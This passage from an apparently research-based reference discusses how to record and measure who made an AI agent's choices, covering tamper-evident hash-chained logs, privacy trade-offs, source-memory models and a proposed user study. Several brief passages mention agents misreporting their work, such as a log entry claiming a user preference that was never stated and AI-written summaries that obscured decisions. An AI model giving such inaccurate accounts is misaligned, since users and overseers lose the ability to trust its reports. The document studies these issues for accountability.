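Access to the record matters most when the user and the company disagree. If the preset caused the non-refundable booking, the company holds the evidence but has a reason not to look for it. The user should at least be able to get the record of their own booking, including any preset that affected it, even if the company keeps the rest of its instructions private.

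### Missing entries and altered ones

If a log contains no approval, the agent may have acted without one, or the software may have failed to save it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase could help distinguish the two. For example, the hotel product could log "approval step started" and "approval step finished". If the log showed no click between them, that would mean the user hadn't clicked.

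Some influences on an agent's choices leave no entry in the record. For example, training might make an agent favour well-known hotel chains, and better logging can't reveal that. A record can at most show what the agent read and which options were available, and mark the source of the choice as "not established".

Waiting until something goes wrong makes it harder to reconstruct who chose what and why. Luthra and colleagues cite Kalinin and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct decisions from the records of scientific microscopes but couldn't fully recover the reasons. Nian and colleagues report that investigators can recover some, but not all, information about responsibility without conventional logs.

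Someone may also change a record later. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter an entry undetected. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. A hash-chained log links each entry to the one before it. Outsiders can check a signed log without trusting the company that produced it.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from some data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. In a chain, the calculation also includes the previous code:

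hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 14 from "approval: none" to "approval: user", its hash changes and no longer matches the one used for entry 15. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the user or an independent party needs to hold a signed copy of one of those hashes. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to omit them.

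A signature protects the record from later changes, but the record can still be wrong from the start. If the agent writes "the user preferred the cheaper rate" when the user said nothing about refunds, the signature will preserve the false statement. Storing the user's exact words next to the agent's interpretation is therefore important.

### Privacy and the effort of reading

The most useful entries are often the most private. A saved prompt may contain the user's emails, address and travel plans, and a screenshot of the payment page may show part of a card number. A thief who obtains a complete log gets all of this in one place. The log can also expose other people, such as a colleague whose message the agent read while checking the conference dates.

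Recording less would help, but the user may not know which choice they will need to ask about. One compromise is to keep the detailed material for a limited time and the short decision record for longer. The product could store the screenshot separately and put only its hash in the log. The user could then delete the screenshot without breaking the chain, but they would lose the evidence of what was on the screen.

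People also have to be willing to read the record. In the Aporia study, participants rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and the tests that checked each decision 3.3. The tests gave more detail about what the code should do, but the Decision Bank's short list was easier to use. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with the tests, and the researchers concluded that programmers needed something they could take in at a glance.

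If a booking took 40 actions and the record had nine fields for each, the hotel user would get 360 entries, mostly about opening pages and filling in forms. The confirmation email could instead include one sentence, with a link to the full record so the user could check it: "Our default setting selected the non-refundable rate; free cancellation was available for $21 more." The user could read this on the day of the booking, when they might still be able to change the room.

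## How to measure whether attributions are right

A sentence in the confirmation email might help the hotel user say who chose the refund terms, but a study would have to test that. Researchers would have to know who made each choice, ask users about it later and check their answers. Zindulka and colleagues did this for sentences people wrote with a chatbot, but nobody appears to have done it for an agent's actions.

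### Knowing the right answer

To score attributions, researchers need a *ground truth*, the independently known source of each action. They can assign the sources in advance or work them out from logs.

Zindulka and colleagues controlled when participants could use the chatbot by switching it on and off. This gives researchers a reliable record to check attributions against, but only for what they control, and participants still chose which of the chatbot's ideas to use.

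If researchers check attributions against logs, they can let people do their own work in their own way. But they would have to leave out any choice whose source the log doesn't establish, and those may be the choices users find hardest to attribute. They also need the full log rather than a summary. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), developers who kept logs of their AI sessions found that AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured" how the agent had made its decisions.

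Researchers can also write questions about each person's own work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Afterwards, students answered questions about their code without looking at it, such as which of two equivalent snippets it contained. The students who used the agent built more accurate games but understood their code much less well.

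An AI model wrote the wrong options for these questions, so students might have been able to recognize them by their style. To check, two other students answered 12 questions without having seen the code. They got 38% right, where chance would give 50%. A study of agents could similarly apply Nisbett and Wilson's test to attributions by showing outsiders the receipt and asking them who probably chose the refund terms.

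### Asking about each choice

Users asked to list the choices an agent made would probably miss many of them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, 73 experienced users described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Participants then read scenarios illustrating some of 23 kinds of failure. Of the 16 who read about an agent being too positive, 13 said they had experienced this, but none of the 73 had mentioned it earlier. Across the 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure was unrelated to how often they recognised it (correlation −0.06). Participants were asked for only one example, which limited what they could report, but the result is still a reason to name each choice in the question, as in "Who decided that the room would be non-refundable?"

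However, naming a choice may make people think they remember it, so researchers need distractors, which are questions about choices that never arose, such as who asked for a late checkout when nobody did.

The distractors mustn't be too easy to reject. Zindulka and colleagues used new sentences, some about problems participants had worked on and others about unfamiliar problems. Participants correctly rejected 82% of the sentences about unfamiliar problems but only 61% of those about familiar problems, even though these sentences contained distinctive names. If the study had used only unfamiliar problems, false recognition would have looked much rarer.

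Testing people after only one delay can't show whether they forgot a choice or never noticed it, so researchers need both an early test and a later one. They should use different people for each, because the early test would remind participants of the choices. They also have to decide whether to announce the test in advance. Balepur and colleagues didn't announce theirs, which is closer to ordinary use, but people who know they will have to disclose their use of AI may pay more attention.

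### Choosing the possible answers

If the only options are "me" and "the agent", a user who knows that a preset determined the refund terms can't answer correctly. A user who has no idea still has a 50% chance of guessing right. A better set would be "me", "the agent", "both", "neither" and "don't know".

The label "both" needs a definition, or people will use it whenever they are unsure. One solution is to ask about each role separately. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) analysed 22 interviews with chatbot users and classified intention and execution separately as human, AI or hybrid. The researchers credited only the AI when someone merely acknowledged the chatbot's suggestion, and added human execution when the person acted on it. A study of agents could ask who proposed, settled and approved each choice.

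A sliding scale is less suitable because no point on it is the correct answer to who chose a particular hotel rate. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) used a seven-point scale, from sole authorship by the participant to sole authorship by the tool, which measures how people share credit for a whole program. Of 29 students who had used ChatGPT, two claimed sole authorship, 16 would have acknowledged ChatGPT or listed it as a secondary author, and 11 considered it a co-author or the primary author.

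A "don't know" option reduces lucky guesses, but it makes scores depend on how willing people are to guess. Suppose two people each know the source of 10 out of 20 choices. One answers "don't know" to the rest and gets 10 right. The other guesses between two options for each of the rest and gets about 15 right. The second person scores higher if researchers count correct answers, but lower if they count the share of given answers that were right (about 75% versus 100%). The option can also hide partial knowledge, according to *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option*, a paper on tests of knowledge about autism. For example, a user may be sure that they didn't choose the rate but not know whether the agent or a preset did.

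Researchers could let people say "don't know" and then ask for their best guess. They could also ask how people reached each answer. In *Who Said What?*, a study of memory for witnesses' accounts, participants said whether they remembered an answer specifically, had a more general memory of it, or were guessing.

### Scoring "who" and "why" separately

A user may know that the agent chose the rate but be wrong about the reason, or may correctly give the reason as "to save money" but believe they chose the rate themselves. A combined score would not show which of the two the user got wrong.

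Answers about why an agent acted are harder to score than answers about who chose the action, because researchers often don't know the real reason. They do know why an agent picked the cheapest rate if a preset removed all the others. But if the agent chose freely, they know only the reason it gave, so they can score whether the user remembers that reason but not whether it is true.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score but may suggest reasons people wouldn't have thought of. With open answers, someone has to judge whether "it seemed like better value" means the same as "it was the cheapest". Researchers often use an AI model for this, with mixed success. Balepur and colleagues used one to check students' code against concrete rules, such as whether the page was centred. It agreed almost perfectly with a researcher on code from 20 students (kappa = 0.96). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich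 used a model to judge whether an agent's log supported its claims, and the kappa was only 0.185.

AI graders can also be too generous. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a model that judged suggested design improvements in place of people had a false positive rate of 43%. Telling it to be more conservative raised its agreement with the human majority from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.48. A newer model reached 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.72 with one another.

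Suppose 30 of 100 users give the right reason. A grader that passes all of those and 43% of the other 70 would count 60 as right. The error could also favour one condition. If decision records lead people to write longer, more confident explanations, a lenient grader might score those people higher even if they understand no more than the others.

Two people should therefore grade a sample without knowing which condition each answer came from, and researchers should check the model's errors separately in each condition. Human grades aren't perfect either. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) lists disagreement between human raters as a limitation of its comparisons.

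Researchers may also want to know whether people who remember who chose an agent's action also tend to remember why. *The importance of truth* describes a model for testing whether remembering one detail about a source makes remembering another more likely. If this is true of agents' actions, a record that reminds users of the reason for an action might also help them remember who chose it.

### Separating memory from guessing

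The percentage of correct attributions reflects both memory and guessing. If the agent made nine out of ten choices in a study, someone who remembered nothing could score 90% by always answering "the agent". *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* describes research in which people used such proportions when they had forgotten a source, guessing in line with how often they had met each one.

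A *multinomial processing tree* separates the two. It is a diagram of the steps that could lead to each answer, with a probability for each step. Researchers choose the steps and then find the probabilities that best reproduce the answers people gave.

Zindulka and colleagues fitted a tree to the answers about where ideas came from. In their tree, a participant first recognises having worked on the sentence, with probability *d*. If so, they remember the source of the idea with probability *s*. If they don't remember it, they guess "AI" with probability *g* and "my own" otherwise. The probability of a correct answer is therefore:

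- for an AI idea: d × [s + (1 − s) × g]
- for the participant's own idea: d × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − g)]

The estimates were d = 0.86, s = 0.39 and g = 0.43. For 100 AI ideas, they imply the following, with rounded figures that don't add up exactly:

1. Participants recognise 86 and fail to recognise 14.
2. They remember that about 34 of the 86 came from the AI.
3. They guess the source of the other 52. They correctly guess "AI" for about 23 and claim about 30 as their own.

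They get about 56 right in total, but only 34 of those through memory. Guesses favour the participant, because *g* is below one half.

The tree can separate *s* from *g* because guessing "AI" more often raises accuracy on the AI's ideas but lowers it on the participant's own. The estimates imply that, among recognised ideas, participants correctly attributed about 65% of the AI's and 74% of their own. Adding these proportions and subtracting 1 cancels out the guessing and leaves 0.39, the value of *s*. This assumes that people remember the source equally well for both kinds of idea.

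For the wording, *s* was 0.62 and *g* was 0.60, so guesses favoured the AI. But "remembered" includes anything that helped people tell the sources apart, such as recognising their own style in the sentence on the screen.

#### What the averages hide

Zindulka and colleagues found that their tree reproduced the average answers well but didn't capture how answers to different items varied together. They suggest that some sentences contained better clues than others, and they describe the estimates as "summaries of average behaviour". They also fitted separate trees for ideas and wording, because a joint tree couldn't reproduce how closely the two answers were linked.

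Participants did worst on AI ideas that they had put into their own words, identifying the source correctly only 37.7% of the time. The averages can't explain this result. People with no memory of the source who guessed "AI" 43% of the time would have been right about 43% of these ideas, so participants' guesses must have depended on who had written the sentence.

A rough calculation from the accuracy in each workflow puts memory (*s*) at about 0.30 and guessing (*g*) at about 0.11 when participants had written the sentence, and at about 0.43 and 0.63 when the chatbot had written it. Guessing differed much more than memory, which fits the earlier evidence that people judged an idea's origin by its wording.

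#### How the tree affects the result

The estimates also depend on which steps the researchers include. In Zindulka and colleagues' tree, people never claim to recognise a sentence they have forgotten. But participants claimed to recognise about 29% of sentences they had never seen, so they probably guessed correctly about some forgotten ones too. The standard tree, which *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* applies to memory for cheaters' faces, includes a step for such guesses.

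Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, describe another tree, in which people may first recall the whole episode, including the source. If that fails, they may still recognise the item alone. Both trees can produce the same answers as Zindulka and colleagues' estimates:

| Tree | Recognition | Source memory | Sources remembered per 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
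| Zindulka and colleagues | 86% of ideas | 39% of recognised ideas | 34 |
| Standard, with lucky recognition | 57% of ideas | 59% of recognised ideas | 34 |
| Whole episode first | 79% of ideas whose source is forgotten | 34% of all ideas | 34 |

The second row assumes that people are as good at spotting new sentences as old ones, which makes true recognition 86% − 29% = 57%. "Source memory" ranges from 34% to 59% for the same answers, so comparing it between studies that used different trees would be misleading. The number of sources remembered per 100 ideas is safer to compare.

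Cooper and colleagues applied two trees to data from six groups, including younger and older adults and people with memory problems. The two trees led to different conclusions about which kind of memory differed between groups. They conclude that there is "no theory-neutral way of scoring data". Some psychologists also doubt that memory works in all-or-nothing steps and prefer models in which its strength varies continuously. Researchers should therefore choose the tree before they see the results and publish the raw answers with the estimates.

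### Comparing confidence with accuracy

People are well *calibrated* if their confidence matches how often they are right. About 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence should be correct.

Overall calibration compares average confidence with average accuracy. Suppose a user answers 20 questions, reports 80% confidence each time and gets 16 right. Their overall calibration is perfect, but their confidence doesn't show which four answers are wrong. Researchers can check item by item whether confidence is higher for correct answers, as Zindulka and colleagues did.

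The confidence scale needs a clear meaning. Zindulka and colleagues used a scale from "very unsure" to "very sure", so a rating of 80 didn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right. Asking people "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" would let researchers compare the ratings directly with accuracy.

At the end, researchers can ask people to estimate how many answers they got right. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* reports a memory experiment in which people gave separate estimates for two kinds of item. A study of agents could ask separately about the user's choices and the agent's, since someone may be right that they remember their own instructions but wrong that they remember everything else.

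### A proposed study of agents

The design below is this reference's own proposal.

Participants use an agent for four tasks on test websites, such as booking a hotel and buying a gift. The tasks contain 32 choices of known origin, eight of each kind:

- Me: the participant decides something, such as the type of bed, and includes it in the request.
- The agent: the participant leaves something open, and the agent picks from several suitable options that no preset or label favours.
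- Both: the agent suggests two options and the participant selects one.
- Neither: a preset in the software removes all the options but one before the agent sees them.

The researchers vary the origin of each choice across participants. For some, the agent picks the bed and a preset fixes the refund terms. If the origins were the same for everyone, people could score well just by knowing what agents usually do.

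Participants return after an hour or a week for a surprise test. They answer from memory alone, with the agent's report, or with decision records, which makes six groups. The test covers the 32 choices and 16 distractors. Unlike those in Zhao and colleagues' trace-reading test, the questions don't indicate where to look. Another group, who never did the tasks, answers from the receipts alone.

For each choice, participants say whether it arose, who made it and why, and how likely they think their answer about who made it is to be correct. They can answer "don't know", but then give a best guess. The researchers also record how long participants spend with the report or records. They don't measure intentional binding, because in experiments by Didion and colleagues it didn't detectably depend on who had chosen.

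A processing tree is useful only for the groups who answer from memory. People with a record in front of them can look up the source, so an answer the tree counts as "remembered" may have been looked up. The main comparison therefore uses a simpler measure, which is how many of the agent's choices people attribute correctly after a week. It compares people who have decision records with people who have the agent's report.

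| Result after a week | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More accurate with records than with the report | The records supply something the report leaves out or makes hard to find |
| Equally accurate with both, and better than from memory | For tasks like these, a short report is enough |
| No better with either than from memory | People aren't reading them or can't interpret them, and the time spent may show which |
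| Less accurate with the report than from memory | The report is misleading people, perhaps by crediting them with the agent's choices |

The tests after an hour would help explain the results of the others. If people can't recognise the agent's choices after an hour, they probably never noticed them, and the product should tell them about each choice when the agent makes it. If they do well after an hour but badly after a week, they have forgotten, and a later reminder might be enough.

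If records help people identify who chose an action but not why, they would still help someone dispute a purchase, though not prevent the same mistake. Researchers should also check whether records make people more confident when they are wrong, as the new interface did in the third study of Magentic-UI.

The study would need several hundred people. *Trustworthy Tricksters* calculated that 104 participants giving 80 answers each (8,320 in total) would provide a 95% chance of detecting a small effect with a processing tree. At 48 answers per person, 174 people would be needed to reach the same total, and comparing separate groups would probably take more. A pilot could help set the exact number.

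Even a clear advantage for decision records would show only that people can use them when a researcher asks them to. Researchers could test whether people would use them unasked by putting a link to the record in a real confirmation email and counting how many people open it.
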